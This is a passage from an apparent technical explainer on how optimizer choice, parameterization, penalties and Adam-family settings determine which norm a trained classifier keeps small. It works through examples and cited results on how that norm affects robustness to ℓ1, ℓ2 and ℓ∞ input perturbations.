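Sign descent is now 34 times as robust as coordinate descent against ℓ1 attacks, up from 1.3 times with two inputs. Against ℓ∞ attacks it is the worst of the three, with about a third of coordinate descent's radius. Coordinate descent is the best against ℓ∞ attacks and the worst against the other two kinds of attack.

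The ℓ∞ gap stays below a factor of 3 in this example however many inputs we add, because the first input is only three times as large as the rest. The gap can be much larger on other data. If the other 99 inputs are close to zero instead of 1, sign descent still weights all 100 inputs equally, so its ℓ∞ radius falls to about 0.03, while coordinate descent's stays at 3.

For any separable dataset with d inputs, there is a limit to how much a mismatch can cost. Let u be the classifier that gradient descent approaches and v the one that coordinate descent approaches, both scaled so that their smallest score is 1. Then

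‖u‖₁ ≤ √d ‖u‖₂ ≤ √d ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d ‖v‖₁.

The middle inequality holds because u has the smallest ℓ2 norm of all classifiers scaled in this way. The ℓ∞ radius is 1 divided by the ℓ1 norm, so gradient descent's radius is at least 1/√d of the best possible. A similar argument gives the same bound under ℓ1 attacks. Coordinate descent and sign descent can each have a radius up to d times smaller than the best possible under the attack that the other resists best. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the worst-case factor is about 55 for gradient descent and 3,072 for the other two. By this worst-case measure, gradient descent is the safest of the three if the attack norm is unknown.

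### Experiments on synthetic data

Faghri and colleagues tested the pairs on synthetic data with 100 input dimensions. They drew each training point from a standard normal distribution and labelled it with a random linear rule, so a linear classifier could always separate the classes. The ratio of dimensions to training points, d/n, was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, so the training sets ranged from 100 points down to about three. They ran each experiment for 10,000 steps with three random seeds. They tuned the methods' learning rates, and for gradient descent they used a line search, which tries several lengths for each step and picks one.

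To measure robustness, they attacked each trained classifier with perturbations of increasing size and recorded the largest size at which it still made no errors on the training points. Researchers usually evaluate nonlinear models this way. For linear models, the margin gives this size exactly, so they also computed the margins and compared them with the largest possible margins, which they found by convex optimization.

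The results matched the corollary. Coordinate descent found the classifier most robust to ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent the one most robust to ℓ2 attacks, and sign descent the one most robust to ℓ1 attacks. One sentence in the paper lists coordinate descent for ℓ2, but this appears to be a mistake, since it contradicts the corollary. The gaps between the optimizers widened as d/n increased.

We should expect this widening, because fewer training points leave more classifiers to choose from. In the extreme case, there is a single training point. If its 100 inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution, it has an ℓ1 norm of about 80, an ℓ2 norm of about 10 and an ℓ∞ norm of about 2.75. By the same calculation as in the worked example, the radius against ℓ1 attacks would be about 80 for sign descent, 36 for gradient descent and 2.75 for coordinate descent. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the order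 would reverse, with radii of about 0.8 for sign descent, 1.25 for gradient descent and 2.75 for coordinate descent.

Coordinate descent fell slightly short of the best possible margin. Faghri and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of steps and note that it converged more slowly than gradient descent. Adversarial training also found the most robust classifier, but they gave it the maximal radius in advance, which a practitioner would not normally know.

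This is good evidence that the theoretical limit can appear after a realistic number of steps. It is weaker evidence about real data, because the synthetic data met the separability assumption by design and the measurements covered only the training points.

### Is the robustness free?

Faghri and colleagues go beyond this pairing and claim that the right optimizer gives guaranteed robustness "without the additional cost and trade-off of adversarial training". The trade-off they mean comes from having to choose the perturbation size ε before adversarial training starts.

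Even the correct ε may not be enough, because adversarial training minimizes an average loss. Suppose one classifier gives each of 100 worst-case training inputs a barely correct score of 0.1. Another gives 99 of them a score of 3 and gets the last one wrong, with a score of −1. The average logistic loss is 0.64 for the first and 0.06 for the second, so minimizing it selects the classifier that makes a mistake. This problem arises only when no classifier can bring the worst-case loss to zero, as Faghri and colleagues assume in their version of the argument. Otherwise, scaling up the first classifier's weights would fix it.

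A maximally robust classifier avoids both difficulties by definition, so the claim is correct in the sense that robustness does not reduce accuracy on separable training data.

But in practice, robustness matters on new inputs, where the guarantee is weak. If the robust radius is ε and a test input lies at distance r from a training point of the same class, the classifier labels it correctly and resists perturbations of size up to ε − r. If r is larger than ε, the guarantee doesn't cover the input. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints ensure perfect accuracy only near the training set and that they have not studied generalization. Whether matching the norms helps on unseen inputs depends on the data.

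The maximal radius can also be tiny. Suppose two training images from different classes differ by at most 0.02 in every pixel. The image halfway between them is within 0.01 of both, so any label it receives is wrong for one of them. No classifier can then have an ℓ∞ radius above 0.01 on these data, which is less than a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The limit is stricter for linear classifiers, because the same argument applies to weighted averages of the training points in each class. Adding training points can therefore never raise the maximal radius. Even if an optimizer finds the most robust classifier available, attacks too small for people to notice can still change its predictions.

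There is also a trade-off between attack norms. In the example with 100 inputs, coordinate descent provides ℓ∞ robustness, but its ℓ1 radius is 34 times smaller than sign descent's. Training may not provide the kind of robustness a user needs. In *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Faghri (2022) notes that the training mechanisms give maximal robustness to types of perturbation not commonly used in adversarial attacks.

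The scale of the inputs matters too, because the guarantee applies to the inputs as the optimizer receives them. If a preprocessing step divides each pixel by its standard deviation, gradient descent maximizes the ℓ2 radius in the rescaled units. A small change in the original image to a pixel that varies little then counts as a large perturbation, so the classifier may be less robust than expected against attacks on the original image.

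Finally, the claim that robustness requires no extra computation depends on which version of the optimizer we use. Ordinary training takes less computation per step because it does not construct attacks. But plain gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction at a rate of only 1/log t. Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations can approach it at a rate of about 1/√t if the perturbation size is suitably close to the maximal radius. For a linear model, the worst-case perturbation has a simple formula, so the extra work per step is small, and adversarial training could reach a given accuracy in far fewer steps. Normalized gradient descent has a similar rate without adversarial examples or knowledge of the maximal radius, so it is a better basis for the claim.

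## Can the same effect be had by changing the parameterization or the regularizer?

Coordinate descent reaches the linear classifier most robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but it updates only one weight per step, which is slow in a model with millions of weights. Gradient descent can reach the same classifier if we add a penalty to the loss or change the model's parameterization, which is how its function depends on the trainable weights. Neither change alters which functions the model can express.

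The parameterization matters because steepest descent measures step length in the trainable weights. If the optimizer trains a vector u, and the classifier's weights w are a function of u, two steps of equal length in u can change w by very different amounts.

### Squaring the weights

The standard example is the diagonal linear network, which writes each weight as a difference of two squares:

w = u₊² − u₋²,

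where the squares apply entry by entry and the optimizer trains both u₊ and u₋. The score is still w·x, so the classifier is still linear in its input. (The name comes from drawing it as a two-layer network in which each hidden unit connects to a single input.) The second square makes negative weights possible. It also lets training start from w = 0 with u₊ and u₋ equal but not zero, which matters because at u = 0 every slope is zero and gradient descent would never move.

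Let u stand for both vectors together. This network is homogeneous, meaning that scaling u by c > 0 multiplies the score by a fixed power of c, here c². Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved in 2019 that once the training loss of such a network is low enough, gradient flow heads toward a direction that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest ‖u‖₂ among all u that give every training point a score of at least 1.

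To see what a small ‖u‖₂ means for w, take one input at a time. The sum u₊ᵢ² + u₋ᵢ² is at least |u₊ᵢ² − u₋ᵢ²|, which is |wᵢ|, and the two are equal when either u₊ᵢ or u₋ᵢ is zero. Adding over the inputs gives

smallest ‖u‖₂² that produces w = ‖w‖₁.

Minimizing the ℓ2 norm of u is therefore a "disguised" ℓ1 minimization, in the words of Tsilivis and colleagues, who use the identity in adversarial training. Gradient descent on u favours classifiers with a small ℓ1 norm, which best resist ℓ∞ attacks.

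The chain rule shows how this happens during training. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ, gradient flow on u changes wᵢ at the rate −4(u₊ᵢ² + u₋ᵢ²)gᵢ, while gradient flow on w changes it at the rate −gᵢ. With squared weights, a large weight moves faster than a small one with the same slope, so early differences in size grow.

For the training point x = (3, 1) from the previous section, we can solve the equations exactly. Start every entry of u at the same positive number α. The product u₊ᵢu₋ᵢ then stays at α² throughout training, and the weights satisfy

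w₁/w₂ = 3 + (w₂/α²)².

The ratio of the first weight to the second starts at 3, so the weights point along (3, 1), as they do under gradient descent on w. As the weights grow, the ratio increases without limit and their direction approaches (1, 0), which is the solution coordinate descent finds. The robust radius against ℓ∞ attacks rises from 2.5 toward 3.

### How small must the starting weights be?

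The ratio stays near 3 until w₂ is comparable to α². The starting value α therefore determines how long the classifier keeps the ℓ2 solution. The table gives two measurements for the point (3, 1) with the exponential loss.

| Starting value α | ℓ∞ radius when the loss is 10⁻⁶ | Loss at which the ℓ∞ radius reaches 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.97 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2.61 | 10⁻¹⁰¹ |
| 10 | 2.50 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁷⁶ |

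The last of these losses is far too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic to represent. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, found the same pattern more generally. For a diagonal network with D layers and large α, the classifier follows the ℓ2 solution until the loss falls to about exp(−cα^D), where c is a constant. It then passes through intermediate solutions before reaching the sparse one, provided that the training points closest to the boundary stay the same. The classifier eventually reaches the sparse solution for any finite α, but in their simulations this required an extremely small training loss even when α was moderate. At ordinary settings, the classifier matched neither the ℓ2 solution nor the sparse one.

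With the squared loss, waiting longer does not help. If we ask for a score of exactly 10 at (3, 1) and start from α = 1, the weights stop along (3.7, 1) and stay there. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out which solution this is for any dataset. If gradient flow fits the data exactly, it ends at the exact fit with the smallest value of

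Q(w) = α² · sum over i of q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α gives the ℓ2 solution. For large z, it grows like |z| log|z|, so a small α gives nearly the ℓ1 solution. The ℓ1 limit is harder to reach because the rescaled Q differs from the ℓ1 norm by an error of order 1/log(1/α²), and halving that error requires squaring α. Woodworth and colleagues therefore need an exponentially small α to guarantee the ℓ1 solution, but only a moderately large one for ℓ2. They suggest this is why experiments have had trouble showing the ℓ1 limit clearly.

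The balance between the layers' initial weights matters as well as their scale. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) reports that if the two layers of a diagonal network start with very unequal weights, the result moves back toward the ℓ2 solution. Most of these results assume infinitely small steps, but *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the sparse-bias result to ordinary and stochastic gradient descent with any number of layers, under conditions on the step size.

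### When the first-order conditions are not enough

Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees only a KKT point, which meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. For example, at x = (3, 1), the weights u₊ = (0, 1) and u₋ = (0, 0) give w = (0, 1) and a score of 1. These weights meet the first-order conditions, but ‖u‖₂² is 1, three times the minimum, and the ℓ∞ radius is 1 instead of 3. They are not even a local minimum, because shifting a little weight to the first input lowers the norm at the same score. Gradient descent ends up here if u starts at zero for the first input, since a zero entry never moves.

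*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) proves that two-layer diagonal networks can fail in this way. Its counterexample also contains a unit with zero weights, and the paper shows that a KKT point without such units is a global optimum. This condition is of limited use for ℓ∞ robustness because the solutions we want are sparse, with many zeros. Mirror descent gives a stronger guarantee.

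### Mirror descent

Mirror descent applies the gradient step to a transformed copy of the weights. The transformation is the gradient ∇R of a convex function R, called the potential. Each update computes ∇R(w), subtracts the loss gradient times a step size, and transforms the result back to get the new weights. If R is ½‖w‖₂², the transformation leaves the weights unchanged, so the method is gradient descent.

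Training a diagonal network by gradient flow is equivalent to mirror descent on w with infinitely small steps. Since u₊ᵢu₋ᵢ stays at α², arcsinh(wᵢ/(2α²)) changes at the rate −4gᵢ, and the corresponding potential is the function Q above, also known as the hyperbolic entropy. An engineer can therefore get the same bias by running mirror descent on w directly, without doubling the number of trainable weights.

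For linear classifiers, Scott Pesme, Radu-Alexandru Dragomir and Nicolas Flammarion showed in 2024 that the limiting direction depends on the potential's shape far from the origin. For the hyperbolic entropy, that shape is the ℓ1 norm. A diagonal network that starts with every entry of u at the same positive α therefore reaches the maximum ℓ1 margin on separable data, rather than converging to the bad KKT point above.

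Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) extended this to nonlinear homogeneous networks in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*. With the hyperbolic entropy as the potential, the weights approach a KKT point of the margin problem in the ℓ1 norm. With a smoothed version of ‖w‖ₚᵖ, where p ≥ 2, they approach one in the ℓp norm. But the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of weights n if the potential is too flat near zero. For the hyperbolic entropy, the setting they recommend corresponds to α² = 1/(2n), which gives a starting value α of about 0.0007 for a million weights.

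They also trained VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The hyperbolic entropy gave the best validation accuracy and let them delete more weights before accuracy fell, while a potential with p = 10 let them delete fewer. So mirror descent can influence the parameter norm of a realistic network. The experiments did not include adversarial attacks, so whether it also affects robustness is open.

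### The optimizer and the parameterization act together

Squared weights produce an ℓ1 bias only under some optimizers. Sign descent on u favours a small ‖u‖∞, and the smallest ‖u‖∞² that produces w is ‖w‖∞, so it favours a small ‖w‖∞, just as sign descent on w does. At (3, 1), both entries of u₊ grow at the same rate, so w moves along (1, 1). More generally, steepest descent in the ℓp norm on u favours a small sum of |wᵢ|^(p/2).

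| Optimizer | Small when training w | Direction at (3, 1) | Small when training u | Direction at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | ‖w‖₁ | (1, 0) | Sum of √\|wᵢ\| | (1, 0) |
| Gradient descent | ‖w‖₂ | (3, 1) | ‖w‖₁ | (1, 0) |
| Sign descent | ‖w‖∞ | (1, 1) | ‖w‖∞ | (1, 1) |

A diagonal network built for ℓ∞ robustness would lose its benefit if it were trained with sign descent instead of gradient descent. In this example the ℓ∞ radius falls from 3 to 2, which is smaller than the radius from plain gradient descent on w.

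Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, proved a version of the sign descent result for weights that are products of any number of factors, again only up to a KKT point. In their experiments, they generated 80 training points with 100 inputs, only two of which determined the label, and trained for 10,000 steps. Sign descent and Adam both gave much sparser classifiers when each weight was a product of many factors, although the theorem predicts that depth, the number of factors, has no effect.

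The proposed explanation is that small weights move slowly. Under sign descent with L factors of equal size, a weight w moves at a speed proportional to |w|^((L − 1)/L). This is √|w| for two factors and |w|^0.9 for ten. The latter is close to the speed proportional to |w| that biases gradient descent toward sparse solutions when each weight is parameterized as a square. A finite run can therefore end with a sparse classifier even if the theoretical limit is not sparse.

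Adding layers also changes the bias of gradient descent. With D layers, it is biased toward weights with a small sum of |wᵢ|^(2/D). Two layers are right for ℓ∞ attacks, because the sum is then the ℓ1 norm. For D above 2, the sum is no longer a norm and has no matching attack norm. Suppose the weights (0.45, 0.45, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give every training point a score of at least 1, and at least one point a score of exactly 1. The first has the smaller ℓ1 norm (0.9 against 1) and so the larger ℓ∞ radius (1.11 against 1). But gradient descent on a three-layer network is biased toward the second, because its sum is 1 and the first's is 1.17.

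Linear convolutional networks, which pass learned filters over the input, have a similar bias in frequency space. Convolution multiplies the Fourier coefficients of the filter and the input, so these networks act on frequencies like diagonal networks. With two layers, gradient descent favours classifiers that use few frequencies. Faghri and colleagues deduced that these classifiers best resist perturbations whose strength is limited at each frequency. In their test on synthetic data, the network approached the most robust classifier, though slowly.

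### A vanishing penalty

A penalty on the weights sets the norm directly. Take any norm N and minimize

L(w) + λN(w),

where L is the training loss and λ is a small positive number. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved that on separable data, as λ shrinks to zero, the direction of the solution approaches a maximum-margin classifier for N. They stated the theorem for ℓp norms, and Faghri and colleagues observed that the proof works for any norm. The solution is therefore also the most robust classifier against attacks measured in the dual of N.

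With the exponential loss, a smaller λ penalizes large weights less, so N(w) grows without limit as λ goes to zero. At a fixed size N(w) = r, a direction with margin m has a loss between exp(−rm) and n·exp(−rm), where n is the number of training points. Once r is large enough, the factor n no longer matters, so the direction with the largest margin has the lowest loss.

The same comparison shows how small λ must be. If γ is the largest possible margin, the solution's margin falls short of it by at most ln(n)/r, where r is roughly ln(1/λ)/γ. The worst-case shortfall, as a fraction of γ, is therefore about ln(n)/ln(1/λ). For 1,000 points, it is one half at λ = 10⁻⁶ and one quarter at λ = 10⁻¹². In Faghri and colleagues' experiments on synthetic linear data, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ penalties each produced the classifier most robust to the matching attack, and any sufficiently small λ worked.

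On CIFAR-10, shrinking the penalty in TRADES reduced robustness. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed images. Because it penalizes these differences rather than the norm of the weights, the result does not contradict the theorem, but it is a reason not to assume that a tiny penalty is best in a deep network.

The effect of a penalty also depends on the parameterization. Adding λ‖u‖₂² to the loss of a diagonal network amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on w, regardless of the optimizer. Many practical optimizers use decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction in a separate step. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that, with two equal factors per weight, decoupled decay still acts like an ℓ1 penalty under gradient descent. Under sign descent, they found that it acts like a penalty on the sum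 of |wᵢ|^1.5, which produces much less sparsity.

### Which is easiest to use?

For a linear classifier, the penalty is usually the best choice. It works for every norm, needs no special starting point and leaves a convex problem that standard solvers handle well. Squared weights are useful when only gradient descent is available, but they provide only the ℓ1 bias and depend on a small α. Changing the optimizer adds no constant to tune besides the step size, but Tsilivis and colleagues found that coordinate descent, the optimizer suited to defending against ℓ∞ attacks, is hard to scale to large models.

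The ℓ1 penalty loses much of its advantage if plain gradient descent is used to minimize the penalized loss. With the single training point (3, 1) and the exponential loss, the minimizer has direction (1, 0) for any λ below 3. With λ = 10⁻⁶, however, the penalty has almost no influence until the loss falls to about 10⁻⁶. Gradient flow from zero moves along (3, 1), as it would without the penalty, for about 100,000 units of time, and then takes more than 2 million more to bring the second weight down to zero. If training stops before then, the classifier still largely reflects the optimizer's norm. A larger λ takes effect sooner, but with many training points it can reduce the margin.

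## Do Adam, AdamW and Muon behave like the idealized methods?

Most practitioners use Adam, AdamW or Muon rather than plain sign descent or exact spectral descent. These methods add running averages, small constants, random batches and approximations to the idealized steps. Even in a linear model, these additions can change which norm training keeps small, and therefore which attacks the classifier resists best.

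### From Adam to sign descent

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. Each step computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + κ)

where η is the step size and all operations apply to each weight separately. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The stability constant κ, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. (Most papers write it as ε, but ε already denotes the size of an attack.) Standard Adam also rescales both averages early in training because they start at zero, a correction that soon fades.

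If β₁ and β₂ are zero, Adam does no averaging, so m = g and √v = |g|. If κ is also zero, each weight changes by −ηg/|g|, which is the sign descent step.

Averaging does not change the limit when each step uses the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues proved their ℓ∞ parameter-norm result for Adam with both averages but without κ. They assume that β₁ ≤ β₂, that no weight starts with a zero gradient, and that the step sizes shrink toward zero while their sum grows without bound. As the steps shrink, the gradient barely changes over the period the averages cover, so m stays close to g and √v close to |g|.

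The error in m is proportional to η, but the error in √v can be as large as √η, because a square root magnifies small errors near zero. So the guarantee for Adam is weaker than the one for sign descent. The best bound on its shortfall in margin shrinks like 1/t^(1/3), up to a logarithm, compared with about 1/√t for sign descent. Fan and colleagues proved the same rate for Adam with several classes and showed that it does not get worse as the number of classes grows.

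### Two opposite answers about the stability constant

Bohan Wang and colleagues kept the constant in *The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020) and reached the opposite conclusion. They proved that, for homogeneous networks, Adam ends up with the ℓ2 bias of gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues credit the corresponding result for linear classifiers to a related 2022 paper.

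Both results are correct. If we leave out the averages again, each weight moves by −ηg/(|g| + κ). When |g| is much larger than κ, this is a sign descent step. When |g| is much smaller than κ, it is −(η/κ)g, a gradient descent step with a very large step size. On separable data the gradients shrink toward zero, so any positive κ eventually dominates. The ℓ2 result applies after that happens, and the ℓ∞ result applies if it never does.

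We can calculate how long the change takes for the training point x = (3, 1) from earlier sections. Suppose the weights start at zero, the loss is exp(−w·x), η is 0.001 and κ is 10⁻⁸.

| Training loss | Steps | Weights | Robust radius, ℓ1 attacks | Robust radius, ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,500 | (3.5, 3.5) | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4,700 | (4.6, 4.5) | 3.97 | 2.01 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 million | (7.4, 5.6) | 3.75 | 2.14 |
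| 5 × 10⁻²⁹ | 2 × 10²² | (18.6, 9.3) | 3.50 | 2.33 |

The weights follow sign descent's direction, (1, 1), until the loss is about as small as the constant. They then turn toward gradient descent's direction, (3, 1), but too slowly for any real training run to reach it.

Experiments are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers for a million steps on 50 random points with 50 inputs each. Adam approached the ℓ∞ solution both with κ = 10⁻⁸ and with κ = 0, while gradient descent approached the ℓ2 solution. They had generated ten datasets and picked the one on which the two solutions differed most. Fan and colleagues observed both phases, with Adam first favouring the ℓ∞ parameter norm and later the ℓ2 norm. They judge that with typical values of κ, the second phase needs unrealistically long training.

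For a linear classifier trained on the full dataset with default settings, the ℓ∞ result is the better guide. But the effect of the default constant depends on where it appears in the denominator. Zhang and colleagues put it inside the root, as √(v + κ), so a constant of 10⁻⁸ starts to dominate when a gradient falls to about 10⁻⁴, rather than 10⁻⁸ as it would outside the root. The timing also differs between weights. A weight whose input is nearly always close to zero has small gradients, so it can leave the sign descent phase long before the others.

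### Why small batches can change Adam's bias

For Adam, training on small random batches matters more than the constant. Suppose one weight receives gradients of +3 and −1 from two training examples. On the full dataset, the average gradient is 1, and Adam moves the weight by η. If Adam processes one example at a time and its running averages change slowly, m is still about 1, but v is about (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the weight moves by only about 0.45η. A second weight that receives +1 from both examples still moves by η. The step sizes now differ because v averages the squared gradients, and this average is larger than the square of the average gradient when the gradients vary between examples.

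*Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* shows that this can remove the ℓ∞ bias completely. Its clearest example uses data in which all entries of a training point have the same absolute value, such as these four points, all with label +1:

(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3), (4, −4, 4, −4).

Each example then contributes the same amount to v for every weight, so Adam divides all the gradients by the same number. This changes the length of the step but not its direction, which makes Adam a form of normalized gradient descent. The paper proves that Adam with batch size 1 converges to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier on such data if the loss goes to zero and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Full-batch Adam converges to the ℓ∞ maximum-margin classifier on the same points.

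We can see the effect on robustness by solving both margin problems for these four points. Against ℓ1 attacks, the robust radius is 3 for the ℓ∞ solution and 2.53 for the ℓ2 solution. Against ℓ2 attacks, it is at most 1.80 for the ℓ∞ solution and 1.85 for the ℓ2 solution. Changing only the batch size therefore reduces the ℓ1 radius by about a sixth.

The direction Adam converges to with batch size 1 depends on the data. On ten random Gaussian points with 50 inputs, it matched neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ solution, but was closer to the ℓ2 one. Larger batches brought it closer to the ℓ∞ solution. On the points (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 2, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 8), Adam reached the ℓ∞ solution even with batch size 1. The first of these points is much closer to the boundary than the rest, so it eventually supplies almost the whole gradient. When only one example contributes,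 the average of the squared gradients and the square of the average gradient differ only by a constant factor, so Adam again takes sign descent steps.

When β₂ is close to 1, the paper characterizes the general limit as a maximum-margin classifier for a weighted ℓ2 norm,

√(sum over k of Mₖwₖ²),

where Mₖ depends on how large input k is in the training points closest to the boundary. Those points depend in turn on the classifier, so the weights Mₖ and the classifier have to be found together. This analysis covers only batch size 1 and assumes that the direction of the weights converges. In the experiments, β₁ had no effect on the limit when β₂ was 0.95, but lowering β₂ to 0.5 or 0.1 moved the classifier away from the predicted direction.

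Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, avoids the problem by averaging the gradients before taking the sign. With momentum close to 1, the average covers many batches and approximates the full gradient, so its sign is usually right. The same paper proves that Signum comes arbitrarily close to the largest ℓ∞ parameter-norm margin at any batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1. For ten examples and batch size 1, the proof requires a momentum above 0.997 at the very least, but 0.99 was enough on the Gaussian data.

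### Batch size, momentum and variance reduction

*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* extends this analysis to steepest descent in other norms, with batches that change randomly on each pass through the data. Without momentum, its guarantee holds only when each step uses the full dataset, and a small counterexample shows that the result can fail with smaller batches.

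In a version with two classes and a single weight vector, the training points are (1, −0.5) with label +1 and (0.5, −1) with label −1. The weights (1, 1) classify both correctly, and full-batch sign descent from zero moves in that direction. But with batch size 1, the first point always moves the weights along (1, −1) and the second along (−1, 1). The weights therefore stay on the line through these two directions, where every classifier misclassifies at least one of the points. Sign descent with batch size 1 thus fails even to fit the data, regardless of the step sizes or the order of the examples.

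Momentum repairs this by averaging over batches. If each pass consists of K batches, β is the momentum and R is the largest ℓ1 norm of any input, steepest descent with momentum eventually reaches a margin of at least

γ − 2(1 − β)K(K² − 1)R,

where γ is the largest possible margin. The guarantee becomes exact as β approaches 1 or when K = 1. It is very demanding in between. Since γ is at most 2R, the bound is positive for ten batches only if β exceeds about 0.999. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 128 takes 391 steps, and β would have to be within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of 1. Practice looks more forgiving. In a test with 200 synthetic points in ten batches, normalized gradient descent with β = 0.99 approached the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier, while β = 0.5 left a visible gap and no momentum did worse still.

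Variance reduction corrects each batch's gradient instead of averaging gradients over time. At the start of every pass through the data, the algorithm saves a copy of the weights and computes the full gradient there. At each step, it takes the batch gradient at the current weights, subtracts the same batch's gradient at the saved weights, and adds the saved full gradient. As the steps shrink, the current weights stay close to the saved ones, so the two batch gradients nearly cancel and leave the full gradient. The paper proves that with this correction the algorithm reaches exactly the full-batch maximum margin, for any batch size and with or without momentum.

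Variance reduction requires extra gradient computation and has a slower convergence guarantee. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t and no momentum, its bound on the shortfall grows by a factor of K^2.5, or 316 for ten batches. The bound for momentum grows by a factor of K/(1 − β), which is more than 9,900 for ten batches once β is high enough for the guarantee to apply, although the paper describes variance reduction as the slower method. These factors come from worst-case bounds, so they are weak evidence of which method is faster on a particular dataset.

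With batch size 1 and neither remedy, the margin can have no effect on the classifier that training converges to. The paper constructs data in which each input lies along an axis belonging to its class, at an arbitrary distance from the origin. Sign descent and normalized gradient descent then give every example the same influence, so the limit depends on how common each class is and not on the distances. The ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier gives larger weights to classes whose inputs are near the origin, because those inputs are the easiest to push across a boundary, but training one example at a time doesn't make this adjustment.

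### AdamW limits the size of the weights

AdamW combines Adam's step with decoupled weight decay:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η m / (√v + κ),

where λ sets the strength of the decay. To see the effect, replace Adam's step with a sign descent step, which changes each weight by η. The decay removes ηλ|w|, so the two cancel when |w| = 1/λ. A weight beyond that value shrinks, and a weight below it can never cross it.

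Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem

minimize L(w) subject to ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1/λ.

At such a point, each weight either has a gradient of zero or sits at 1/λ or −1/λ, whichever lies in the direction that lowers the loss. For a linear classifier with the usual losses, the problem is convex, so every KKT point is a minimum. The theorem omits the stability constant and requires β₁ ≤ β₂. Xie and Li give a counterexample for β₁ > β₂. The underlying idea is that each step of sign descent with weight decay moves the weights part of the way toward one corner of the allowed cube, as in the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimizing a function over a bounded set.

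Margin maximization is a statement about weights that grow forever, where only their direction matters and only the training points closest to the boundary determine it. AdamW's weights stop at a finite size that depends on λ, and all training points can still affect the result. The two solutions do approach each other as λ shrinks. With the exponential loss and n training points, the maximum-margin classifier scaled to the edge of the cube has a loss of at most n·exp(−γ/λ). AdamW's solution has a loss no larger than that, so its smallest score is at least γ/λ − ln(n), and its margin satisfies

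margin ≥ γ − λ ln(n).

This bound improves much faster than the one for an explicit penalty, where the shortfall shrinks only like 1/ln(1/λ). This is because sign descent steps stay the same length however small the gradient gets, so the weights can reach 1/λ.

The stability constant undermines this argument, because steps do get shorter once the gradients fall below κ. At a point where AdamW stops moving, m equals g and √v equals |g|, so decay and step balance when

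λ|wᵢ| = |gᵢ| / (|gᵢ| + κ).

If |gᵢ| is far above κ, the weight sits at 1/λ, as the theorem predicts. If |gᵢ| is far below κ, the equation becomes |gᵢ| = κλ|wᵢ|, which is the condition for minimizing the loss plus (κλ/2)‖w‖₂². AdamW then behaves as if it had a tiny ℓ2 penalty. Solving the equation for the training point (3, 1) with κ = 10⁻⁸ gives the following results.

| Weight decay λ | Bound 1/λ | Final weights | Robust radius, ℓ1 attacks | Robust radius, ℓ∞ attacks |
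|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | (5.5, 2.9) | 3.53 | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 100 | (6.6, 2.3) | 3.35 | 2.48 |

Without the constant, all three rows would have equal weights and an ℓ1 radius of 4. With the constant, weaker decay moves the classifier toward the ℓ2 solution. Decay also speeds up the change that took Adam 10²² steps, because it erases the effect of early training. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the influence of past steps falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 100,000 steps, and a long run can last that many steps. Full-batch AdamW on easily separable data may therefore lose its ℓ∞ bias sooner than Adam.

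The averages can also make a step exceed the bound when β₂ is larger than β₁, because m then reacts faster than √v to a sudden change in the gradient. A lemma that Zhang and colleagues use implies that a single step can reach 7.3η at the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Xie and Li prove that the average step stays below or close to η if β₁ = β₂ or if ηλ is much smaller than 1 − β₂.

Xie and Li tested this on a two-layer transformer language model, training on the full Penn Treebank dataset at every step, with λ = 1 and λ = 2. The largest weight stayed within 1/λ when β₁ and β₂ were equal and when they were 0.9 and 0.95, but exceeded it when they were 0.9 and 0.999. With half the data in each batch, the largest weight still approached 1/λ, but Xie and Li expect noisier gradients to keep it well below, because noise raises √v without raising m.

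### Muon and approximate spectral descent

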